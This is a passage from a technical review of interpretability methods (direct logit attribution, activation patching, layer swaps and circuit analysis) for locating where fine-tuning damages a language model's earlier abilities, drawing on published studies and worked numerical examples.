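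Finally, the top component may differ from token to token. If a different head accounts for 87% of the loss on each token, the damage is concentrated on each token but spread over the text as a whole. For one head that Rushing and Nanda disabled, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A developer who wants to restore a few heads needs the damage to be concentrated in the same few heads across the whole text.

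### A late change with an early cause

Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds to the final sum, but not its influence on later components, which can be much larger. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect on the prediction, but disabling one had a large total effect.

Either result in the worked example could therefore be misleading. In model B, fine-tuning may have damaged a single early head on which 30 later components depend, so that each now contributes 0.05 less. The calculation would then show spread damage from a single fault. In model A, small changes in many early components may have combined to give one late head a poor input, so the damage would look concentrated even though its causes are spread.

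We can partly resolve this by running a component's old weights on its new input. If *f* is the function that a component computes and *h* is its input, the change in its output is

*f*(ft)(*h*(ft)) − *f*(base)(*h*(base)) = [*f*(ft)(*h*(ft)) − *f*(base)(*h*(ft))] + [*f*(base)(*h*(ft)) − *f*(base)(*h*(base))].

The first bracket is the change due to the component's own weights, and the second is the change it inherited from earlier components. Suppose the head in model A would contribute 0.6 if it kept its base weights but received the fine-tuned model's input. Its contribution fell by 1.3, from 1.8 to 0.5, so it inherited 1.2 of that drop and the other 0.1 came from changes to its own weights. Most of the drop therefore originated earlier in the network, but this calculation doesn't show where.

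Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, calculate the own change for whole layers. They add up these changes across the network and compare the size of the total with that of what the base weights would have added, which gives the fine-tuning share. In eight of nine chat models, a randomly chosen conversation had a larger fine-tuning share than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time. So fine-tuning seems to alter a model's processing less on text that resembles its pretraining data. But the share measures the length of vectors, not their effect on logits, and a small change along *u* can do more harm than a large one in another direction.

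Zhou's experiments suggest that changes in late layers often depend on changes in early layers. Zhou swapped roughly the last 40% of the layers between the base and chat models in the five pairs, then examined the places where the two models first disagreed about the next token. The chat model's late layers raised the margin of its preferred token by 2.44 logits when they followed its own early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. So more than two-thirds of the late layers' effect depended on changes in earlier layers.

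OpenMath2, the maths model that forgot the most in Harmon and colleagues' tests, showed a different pattern. On maths prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.28 logits when they followed its own early layers and by 3.43 when they followed the base model's. Both results concern what the models had learned to prefer, so they don't show which pattern is more common in forgetting.

Later components can also cancel what an earlier one adds. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output from the residual stream. They cancelled an average of 61% of its apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens.

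The head's remaining contribution could still be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly ranked "bottom" above "top", and the head appeared to help. But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head input from unrelated text, its measured contribution barely changed, so the head couldn't have been using the sentence to choose the word.

In a comparison of two models, cancellation can exaggerate the damage to a component. Suppose a head's contribution falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and the combined contribution of the heads that cancel 60% of it goes from −1.2 to −0.6. The margin falls by only 0.4, but the first head's contribution falls by 1.0, or 250% of the total drop.

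### Self-repair

When researchers disable part of a model, later components often change their output in ways that make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured this by giving a model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for, and replacing one attention layer's output at a time with its output from another prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer began to contribute much more to the original answer. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

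Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text too. They disabled individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributed 0.5 to a token's logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely across tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head.

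Some of this is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If *S* and *S*′ are the scales before and after, and no later component responds, then

change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

If the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the scale ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

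Components that normally suppress a prediction can account for more of the repair. In a name-copying task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that usually lower the logits of names the model is about to copy. Disabling the heads that did the copying left these two with less to suppress.

Suppose fine-tuning weakens an attention head's contribution to the logit margin by 1.3, and later components compensate for 0.9 of that. The margin falls by 0.4, so the head accounts for 325% of the fall. If the later components are only responding to the head's weaker output, restoring the head will recover 0.4, because they will stop compensating. If fine-tuning has permanently changed those components, restoring the head could recover the full 1.3 and leave the margin higher than it was in the base model. Direct logit attribution gives the same numbers in both cases.

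It isn't clear how much self-repair follows fine-tuning. These experiments suddenly disabled parts of a finished model, which can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of this. Fine-tuning changes the whole network gradually, so the 70% figure may not apply.

### Choosing candidates for causal tests

Researchers can still use direct logit attribution to choose components for a causal test, such as activation patching. A large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons, so testing each one is slow. Rushing and Nanda argue that components differ so much in importance that self-repair usually won't hide the important ones, although it can affect borderline cases.

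In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested this approach in single models. They looked for the attention heads a model uses to answer a question from a relevant sentence in a long text, when the answer requires understanding the sentence and not just copying it. They scored each head by how much it added to the right answer's logit from that sentence, compared with the rest of the text.

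Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its score on such questions from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, based on where heads attend, left the score at 0.292, and disabling random heads barely changed the score. The model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts it had learned in training.

Removing heads that favour the right answer does not necessarily hurt performance. Gema and colleagues tested this by disabling heads that also contributed strongly to the right answer, but mostly from other parts of the text. The score stayed close to its original level.

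The ranking of individual heads was less reliable. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten under activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend treating the high-scoring heads as important collectively rather than individually.

A shortlist based on direct effects will also tend to omit early components, which act mainly through later ones. If restoring every head on the list recovers little of the lost performance, the damage may be spread across the model, or it may be in an early component that isn't on the list. Testing some early components as well, whatever their scores, would help distinguish these cases.

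### What researchers have tried

No published study seems to have applied direct logit attribution to both a base model and its fine-tuned version on samples of the original training text. The closest studies each differ from this in an important way.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) makes the right kind of comparison, but between two separately trained models. One was trained on normal data, and the other had seen some of its data so many times that it was worse at copying repeated text. The researchers gave both models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice in a row to find out whether the damaged model's induction heads had become weaker or other heads were interfering with them. Both seemed to be happening, but only weakly, and the losses on individual tokens were easier to interpret than the attributions.

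*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examines a real fine-tuned model, but on the narrow task of completing a range of years with a later year. For one attention head, the average size of the output for the starting year rose from 17.31 to 36.72. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits, but it concerns a skill that was being trained. The measurement is also a raw value for a single token, so part of the increase could reflect a change of scale.

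*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to small models at the end of pretraining, so its results can show how the models work before fine-tuning but not what fine-tuning changed.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match. It compared every MLP neuron in four models before and after DPO. For each neuron, it calculated the change in output along a direction associated with toxic text, which had been found with a linear probe. This change is the component part of the two-model formula, with the toxicity direction in place of *u*.

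The changes were spread out and largely cancelled each other out. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in the original models and set them to their average activations in the DPO models. This achieved only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

These results are about the behaviour that DPO was meant to change, measured on prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers. But DPO also made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising its log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69. Yang and colleagues didn't trace that increase to individual neurons.

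They did, however, give the original Llama model the DPO activations for all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity. This achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity and left log perplexity at 1.94. The neurons that made the model less toxic may therefore differ from the ones that made it worse at predicting Wikipedia. The evidence is mixed, though, because the altered model did worse than the DPO model on a second test, which compared each model's output with real Wikipedia sentences word by word.

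## What can activation patching between the two models locate?

Direct logit attribution shows which components contribute less to a prediction after fine-tuning, but not whether reversing those changes would repair the prediction. Activation patching tests this. An activation is any value the network computes while processing a text, such as an attention head's output. Patching means replacing an activation during a run and measuring how the prediction changes.

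### From one model to two

Activation patching usually takes one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the model's activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", and the model favours "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component's output matters for the answer.

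Researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by running both on the same text and replacing an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from the other. Prakash and colleagues did this in 2024 to study how models keep track of objects. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two activations comes from fine-tuning.

Patching can go in either direction. Restoring copies an activation from the base model into the fine-tuned model, on text that the fine-tuned model now predicts badly. If its predictions improve, this one change is enough to undo part of the capability loss. Damaging copies an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model, to test whether it causes part of the capability loss in an otherwise intact network.

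The recovery fraction measures how much of the loss a restoration undoes:

*R* = (patched − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned),

where each term is a model's performance on the same text. If fine-tuning lowered the margin of the right token from 4.0 to 2.5 and a patch raises it to 3.4, then *R* = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. *R* can also be negative, or exceed 1. In the damaging direction, the matching measure is (base − patched) / (base − fine-tuned).

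A high recovery fraction doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the restored component's own weights, because the base activation also depends on the base model's earlier layers. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer gives a recovery of 1 wherever the damage occurred, as long as the output weights haven't changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can look critical only because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. They therefore also swap components' weights, so that each component works on the input it actually receives.

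### Scores that don't add up

Suppose fine-tuning has damaged two attention heads in the same layer. One used to pass on the name of a country, and the other signaled that the question was about its capital. A later MLP layer retrieves "Canberra" only when it receives both. Restoring either head alone then recovers little of the lost performance, but restoring both recovers most of it.

| Heads patched | Share of the loss recovered by restoring | Share of the loss caused by damaging |
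|---|---|---|
| First head only | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second head only | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both heads | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(The last column assumes that the rest of the network accounts for the remaining 0.1 independently.)

The single restoration scores add up to 0.2, which could wrongly suggest that 80% of the loss is elsewhere, perhaps spread over hundreds of components. The single damage scores add up to 1.6, which overstates the loss. The pattern is reversed for heads that can substitute for each other, where restoring either one recovers nearly everything but damaging only one does almost no harm. Testing in both directions therefore helps distinguish the two cases.

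Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, and found that the joint effect exceeded the sum of the layers' individual effects. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for groups of five and 1.59 times for groups of ten. They recommend patching single layers first, and moving on to groups only if the single effects are small.

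A pass-or-fail score can produce the same pattern even when the underlying effects add up. If the right answer's margin has fallen from 1.0 to −1.0 and patching each of two components restores 0.9, then patching either one alone leaves the margin at −0.1 and the answer wrong. Patching both raises the margin to 0.8 and makes the answer right. The recovery fractions for the first component, the second and both together are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9 when measured by the margin, but 0, 0 and 1 when measured by accuracy on that question.

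### The restoration curve

A researcher can find out how many components carry a loss by restoring them cumulatively, starting with the most promising, and plotting the recovery fraction against the number restored. Here are two invented results for a model with 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers.

| Components restored | Recovery if the loss is concentrated | Recovery if the loss is spread |
|---|---|---|
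| 1 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1,056 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both curves end at 1 because restoring every component's output rebuilds the base model's final vector. If fine-tuning also changed the output weights, a curve can end below 1, and no head or MLP layer will account for the remainder. That remainder may be large, since Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting in their models to the output vectors of rare tokens. Freezing other weights with similarly small gradients prevented less than 10% of the forgetting.

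The shape of the curve depends on the order in which components are restored. If the order follows individual scores, the two heads in the Canberra example come after every component that recovers more than 0.1 alone, so the curve may stay low for long and then jump. Choosing the component that helps most at each step doesn't solve this, since neither head helps much until the other is restored. Testing every pair would take 523,776 runs for the heads alone. It takes fewer runs to start with everything restored and put fine-tuned activations back one at a time, beginning with those that matter least. That search would keep both heads restored, because losing either one lowers recovery by 0.8.

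A steep curve is better evidence than a shallow one. It shows that a small set of activations is enough for the repair, provided that the researcher chose the set on one half of the text and measured recovery on the other. A shallow curve may only mean that the search missed the right set. But even a steep curve can begin with late components that only pass on the effects of many small changes earlier in the network.

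Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, measured a curve of this kind for a skill that fine-tuning had added. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to count forward from a given month, for example to find the month four months after June, and tested it on gaps of up to 95 months. Training one version on the correct answers raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. A second version, trained only to move its internal representation of the numbers towards a tidier shape, reached 73.3% without training on any answers.

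Todd and colleagues then patched from the fine-tuned models into the base model, at the last token of the prompt in layer 18. They replaced the residual stream only along the *k* directions in which the two models' vectors differed most. Since this measures a gain, the equivalent fraction is (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base). The table gives this fraction for several values of *k*, calculated from their accuracy scores.

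| Directions patched | Version trained on answers | Version trained on representations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 59% | 47% |
| 16 | 82% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% |

Patching 16 directions raised accuracy to 65.5% and 68.9%. Todd and colleagues describe this as about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. That is correct, but it makes the patch look more effective than it was, because the base model already reached about half of that performance without it. The patch closed 82% and 88% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models. Patching 16 random directions closed less than 1% of it.

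The gain is concentrated in the sense that 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 directions carry most of it at that point. But many heads and neurons can write to the same direction, so a large number of them could still be involved. The experiment's design also made a narrow result more likely, because the prompts all had the same form, the training changed one MLP layer through LoRA at rank 8 or rank 1, and the researchers found the directions on the same prompts they used for the test.

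The most visible change was in the 14 directions that the second training method targeted, which represent the starting month and the number of months to add. Patching only those directions raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. The 16 directions that were effective to patch mostly encoded the sum of the two numbers, which the training had never targeted.

### Does a late change work on its own?

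Patching layer 18 recovered most of the gain in both of Todd and colleagues' models, but the only weights that had changed were in layer 3 or layer 4. Zhou's layer swaps use four runs to measure how much a late change depends on earlier ones.

Zhou gives the base and fine-tuned models the same prompt and lets each pick its most likely next token. As long as they agree, the token joins the text and they go on. At the first disagreement, Zhou scores the fine-tuned model's choice against the base model's:

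*Y*(early, late) = *z*(fine-tuned model's token) − *z*(base model's token).

Here "early" stands for the model that supplies the layers up to a boundary, usually about 60% of the way through the network, and "late" for the model that supplies the rest. The early layers process the whole text, and the late layers take over the residual stream at every token position. With two choices for each part, there are four runs, and they give two measures of what the fine-tuned late layers do:

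effect on base input = *Y*(base, ft) − *Y*(base, base),

effect on own input = *Y*(ft, ft) − *Y*(ft, base).

The interaction is the second effect minus the first. If it is near zero, the late layers work about as well after the base model's early layers as after their own.

| Fine-tuned model | Effect on base input | Effect on own input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
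| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

The late layers of the five instruction-tuned models ranked the fine-tuned model's token first in 51% of cases on their own input, but in only 22% on input from the base model. A researcher who swapped late layers only inside the instruction-tuned models would miss this drop and might wrongly conclude that those layers hold what the models learned.

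The 1.68 logits that the late layers lose on base input don't belong to the early layers either. Rearranging the terms gives

interaction = [*Y*(ft, ft) − *Y*(base, ft)] − [*Y*(ft, base) − *Y*(base, base)],

which is the extra effect of the fine-tuned *early* layers when their own late layers follow them. This part of the change needs both halves, so assigning it to either one would be arbitrary. In OpenMath2, the late change does work alone, at least on maths prompts.

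How much the halves depend on each other varies widely, even among models descended from the same base model. Zhou tested seven public descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 general prompts and found interactions ranging from −0.54 logits for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model. Zhou also trained two more versions, on code and on biomedical text. Both became better at predicting their new material, but their interactions on the general prompts were close to zero.

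The interaction can depend as much on how a prompt asks for a behaviour as on the behaviour itself. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as reversed text or JSON, a standard layout for data. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary requests, and the other to meaningless codes such as "DAX". Training on codes instead of ordinary requests raised the interaction in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou suggests that the early layers must first learn to interpret a code, whereas the base model can already interpret an ordinary request. The size of the interaction was much less consistent than the direction of the shift, and two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction.

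### Setting up the test for a loss

Both studies locate what fine-tuning added. Todd and colleagues patched a skill that the models had gained, and the models had forgotten little. The model trained on answers scored 65.0% on MMLU, compared with 65.4% for the base model, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.75 to 7.78. Zhou scored the token that the fine-tuned model preferred, whether or not it was a better choice.

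To locate a capability loss, the researcher needs the kind of text from the original distribution that the fine-tuned model now predicts worse. The score should be based on the actual next token or the correct answer to a question. The researcher then patches base activations into the fine-tuned model, and the recovery fraction shows how much of the loss each patch undoes. The researcher also needs to test each patch on the fine-tuning task. If a patch removes the new skill along with the damage, it has undone the fine-tuning without separating the damage from the skill.

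To study forgetting with Zhou's four runs, a researcher would only need to keep the disagreements where the base model chose correctly and the fine-tuned model didn't, and reverse the sign of the margin. But Zhou uses the fine-tuned model's output weights in all four runs, so this version would miss any forgetting in the output vectors that Han and colleagues identified. Repeating the runs with each model's own output weights would include it.

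Nobody seems to have published a component-by-component restoration of accidental forgetting on original training text. The nearest work is on unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to remove particular knowledge. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used two methods to make Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo-7B unlearn well-known subjects such as Harry Potter. They then restored parts of the original models, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

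recovery = 1 − (distance of the repaired model's logits from the original's) / (distance of the unlearned model's logits from the original's),

where the distance is the mean squared difference over the next 30 tokens. This is a recovery fraction that measures closeness to the original model in place of performance.

Restoring both the attention outputs and the strength of each neuron's response recovered more than 0.9 at best. Restoring only the neuron responses in the last two or three layers recovered 0.8 or more. Restoring the directions that the neurons write to the residual stream, which are weights, recovered less than 0.001. The altered directions must have kept nearly everything needed for the answers, because the other restorations succeeded with them still in place. The figure below 0.001 would be weak evidence for this by itself, since a direction has no effect while its neuron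 is inactive.

Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods mainly change how a model retrieves knowledge, and that the last MLP layers account for most of the effect. The first conclusion is stronger than the second, because the activations they patched in came from an intact network, so the change that silenced those neurons could lie in earlier layers. Even a few layers are also a large number of units if each contains thousands of neurons. They also found that unlearning altered the models' answers to unrelated questions, which is closer to ordinary forgetting, but they used patching only on the knowledge they had set out to remove.

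In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) patched activations from a damaged model into an intact one. The intact model was a Llama model that could produce facts about invented authors, and the damaged model was a version that had unlearned them. They replaced the intact model's residual stream with the unlearned model's, one layer at a time. If the intact model can still produce a fact from the unlearned model's vectors at layer 10, for example, then the information is preserved at least up to that layer, and whatever prevents the unlearned model from producing the fact happens in later layers.

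Their control is a third model that never learned the facts. At each layer, they calculate

erased share = (damage done by the unlearned model's vectors) / (damage done by the third model's vectors),

where damage is the fall in the log probability of the right answer. If the unlearned model's vectors lower it by 0.5 nats and the third model's by 2.0, the erased share is 0.25. Lee and colleagues limit the share to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers, giving more weight to those where the third model does more damage. As a check, they scored 1-billion-weight models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the facts, and got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. The same control would suit accidental forgetting, but it requires training another model without the ability in question, which is affordable only for small models or narrow abilities. Patching whole layers also can't show which heads or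 neurons are responsible.

A few other experiments restored ordinary behaviour that fine-tuning had displaced. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained three models with LoRA on 12 tasks, including some that replaced a normal habit with a new one, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. They then had the fine-tuned models read the prompt through the base model's attention keys and values. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through these stored vectors. The patch mostly removed the new habits but affected learned skills, such as turning words into phonetic spelling, much less.

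Much of the effect came from a few token positions, especially the fixed markers that surround the user's message, so for these habits fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models processed the prompt. Loos and Eberle measured how often the new habit appeared but did not measure the quality of the regained answers. They also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a similar patch made a model write long answers again after it had been fine-tuned to write short ones.

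Palit and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on accidental forgetting, though they adjusted directions rather than components. They fine-tuned a two-layer network that stores facts, then removed the shift that all the old facts shared. This helped less and less as fine-tuning went on, because each fact's vector also drifted in its own direction. The same loss can therefore be concentrated in one direction early in fine-tuning and spread over many later, so a patching study of a single checkpoint could find either.

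Patching only the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head reads, might distinguish attention to the wrong tokens from damage to stored facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this technique during initial training, giving new models the attention patterns of a partly trained one. They found that patterns from late enough in training let the new models skip a long period without progress. They also report that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly corrupts the facts that MLP layers store about the old ones. If that is right, restoring a fine-tuned model's old attention patterns should recover few of those facts.

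### Metrics, coordinates and hybrid states

Measuring patching effects by the right answer's probability can miss components that lower its logit. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the right name, a task in which two attention heads are known to lower that name's logit. With the altered prompt, the name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by at most 0.03, and one of the two went undetected. Measuring the difference between two logits revealed both. Badly forgotten tokens also start with probabilities near zero, so the margin or the per-token loss is a safer choice for them. KL divergence from the base model works too, but it falls with *any* return to the base model's predictions, including its old formatting preferences.

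Patching between models also assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in both. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but training could still rotate the internal representation. Zhou tested this by fitting the rotation that best aligned the two models' vectors on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after, so a single rotation did not cause the interaction, although the test can't exclude more complicated mismatches.

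The hardest problem is that the later layers of a patched network may receive combinations of activations that neither model would produce. Zhang and Nanda show that unnatural inputs can strongly affect patching results. In the name task, they disrupted the prompt by either swapping a name or adding random noise, then restored the same group of heads. This recovered the full logit difference after the swap but only about half of it after the noise, which had also disrupted the heads that read the restored signal. A low recovery fraction between two models could likewise mean that their activations are incompatible, rather than that the damage is spread out.

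Some hybrids produce visibly broken output. Loos and Eberle took models trained to convert requests into structured commands and replaced their keys and values with the base model's for every token, including the answer tokens. As a result, 17% to 41% of the outputs became repetitive loops. An accuracy score alone would have made the skill seem to depend on those keys and values. Other failures are harder to see, so researchers use several controls. One is to put a model's own activations back, which should change nothing. In Zhou's experiments, this reproduced the logits exactly. Zhou also moved the boundary between the early and late layers. The average interaction stayed positive for all boundaries from 40% of the way through the network to the last layer, though it shrank from 1.67 to 0.34 logits.

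A useful further control for forgetting would be to apply the same restoration to original text that the fine-tuned model still predicts well. If the patch makes those predictions worse, it does harm of its own, so the recovery fraction on the forgotten text probably understates what those components could restore.

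## Do the circuits behind old abilities break in a few places or in many?

Activation patching can identify heads whose outputs from before fine-tuning restore a correct prediction, but it doesn't explain what those heads do. Researchers who study circuits first work out how the base model performs one task and which heads carry out each step, then check the same steps after fine-tuning. If a model loses an ability that depended on 70 heads, this comparison could show whether a few heads at one step failed or all 70 got slightly worse.

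Most of these studies concern abilities that fine-tuning improved or that researchers deliberately damaged. One tries to explain accidental forgetting, but it examined the circuit for the new task rather than the circuits for the abilities that got worse.

### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison in a real language model, using an entity-tracking task. A prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should answer "apple".

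In Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps. One group of heads gathers information where the box appears in the list. A second group, at the box's label in the question, computes the position of the correct object in the list. A third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the position heads with those from another prompt, the model tended to name the object in the original list at the position that was correct for the other prompt.

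They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average and leaving the MLP layers unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
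| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

The 72 heads in Llama's original circuit account for about 44% of the improvement from fine-tuning in Goat and 38% in FLoat. In Goat, those heads scored 7 points higher than in Llama, while the whole model gained 16. The rest of the improvement needed additional heads. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the old circuit reproduces at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, but that figure includes what Llama could already do. When they searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, roughly including the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

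The improvement was greatest at the last step. Copying the fourth group's outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama was enough to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and copying the third group's outputs produced part of the gain. As with any activation patch, the copied outputs may also reflect improvements in earlier heads.

Goat and FLoat improved at tracking boxes even though their fine-tuning data was arithmetic. Forgetting is also a side effect of training on something else, so it might similarly weaken one step of a circuit and leave the rest in place. That can't be confirmed from these models, because none of them got worse at the task.

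### Damaging a circuit on purpose

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* degraded GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, by training it on wrong answers. The main task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should answer "Rebecca", the name that appears only once.

Three kinds of attention head matter most here. Name movers copy a name from earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Negative name movers, like the heads Zhang and Nanda nearly missed, lower the logit of the right answer.

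The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct sentences. The average margin of the right name over the wrong one rose from 3.55 logits to 11.56 after three passes through the data, and to 26.83 after 100. Most of this increase came from heads already in the circuit, which kept the same functions but had stronger effects. Heads that had joined the circuit accounted for about a fifth of the circuit's margin after three passes and less than 2% after 100. Even the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, became stronger.

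They then trained separate copies of the model on three kinds of corrupted sentence, with 6,360 examples of each.

| Change to the sentence | Example ending | Main effect on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random name as the answer | Mark gave flowers to Stephanie | Name movers stopped copying the right name |
| Repeated name as the answer | Mark gave flowers to Mark | Name movers and negative name movers swapped targets |
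| Random name as the giver | Tim gave flowers to Rebecca | No significant change |

When the model was fine-tuned with random names as answers, the name movers changed most, but the study traces the fault to the S-inhibition heads, which had begun to steer the name movers away from *both* names in the sentence. Someone looking for the most altered heads could therefore have found the consequence before the cause. Measuring accuracy wouldn't have revealed the damage at first either. After three passes, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a sentence where Mary was correct, but with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", a name that wasn't in the sentence.

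Training on the repeated name did more damage. After five passes, the average margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, the negative name movers suppressed it, and disabling the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. Patching attention patterns from the damaged model into the original showed that most of the harm came through heads in the original circuit, though a few other heads also contributed. One head in the ninth layer had become a new name mover for the wrong name.

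The study concludes that the corruption is localised, which is true in the sense that it mostly affected the heads that perform the task. But the training data contained thousands of wrong answers to this exact task, so we would expect the gradients to change those heads. Accidental forgetting doesn't come from training on wrong answers to a particular task, so it may not follow the same pattern.

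Retraining on correct sentences restored both the performance and the original roles of the heads. It took three passes for the model trained on random names and five for the one trained on repeated names, or about 1,900 and 3,200 training steps. The damage had taken the same numbers of passes, and the researchers didn't compare the recovery with a model that had never known the task, so the speed alone doesn't suggest that any of the old circuit remained. However, the same heads returned to the same roles, which suggests that something of it did remain.

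The study's other task, completing a range of years with a later year, gave similar results, but more of the change was in the MLP layers. After three passes of training on examples with earlier years as the answer, most of the attention heads had dropped out of the circuit, and an important MLP layer had switched from promoting later years to promoting earlier ones. Three passes of training on correct examples reversed this, and a head that had dropped out returned to the circuit.

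The study also tested four models fine-tuned on broader data, which is closer to ordinary practice. One model's training data included the name task. Two of the others improved without being trained on the task, with margins of 5.39 after fine-tuning on instructions and 4.50 after fine-tuning on maths papers. The third, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, declined from 3.55 to 3.46. This is the study's only apparent case of accidental forgetting, and the decline is too small to show much about where circuits break.

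### Which heads survive SFT and RL?

Rojas Nunez and colleagues tried to explain accidental forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training that model with RL. They searched the original model and both trained versions for the attention heads involved in answering chemistry questions.

They found each circuit by training a mask. Every head gets a value *m* between 0 and 1, which blends its output on the original question with its output on an altered one:

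*a* = (1 − *m*) *a*(original) + *m* *a*(altered).

The altered question might concern a different molecule or list the answer options under different letters. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

−log *P*(answer to the altered question) + *λ* Σ *m*,

where the second term penalises the use of many heads. The heads that remain switched on at the end are the circuit.

| | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
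|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit, out of 576 | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the base circuit kept | – | about 52% | about 68% |
| Share expected by chance | – | 46% | 51% |

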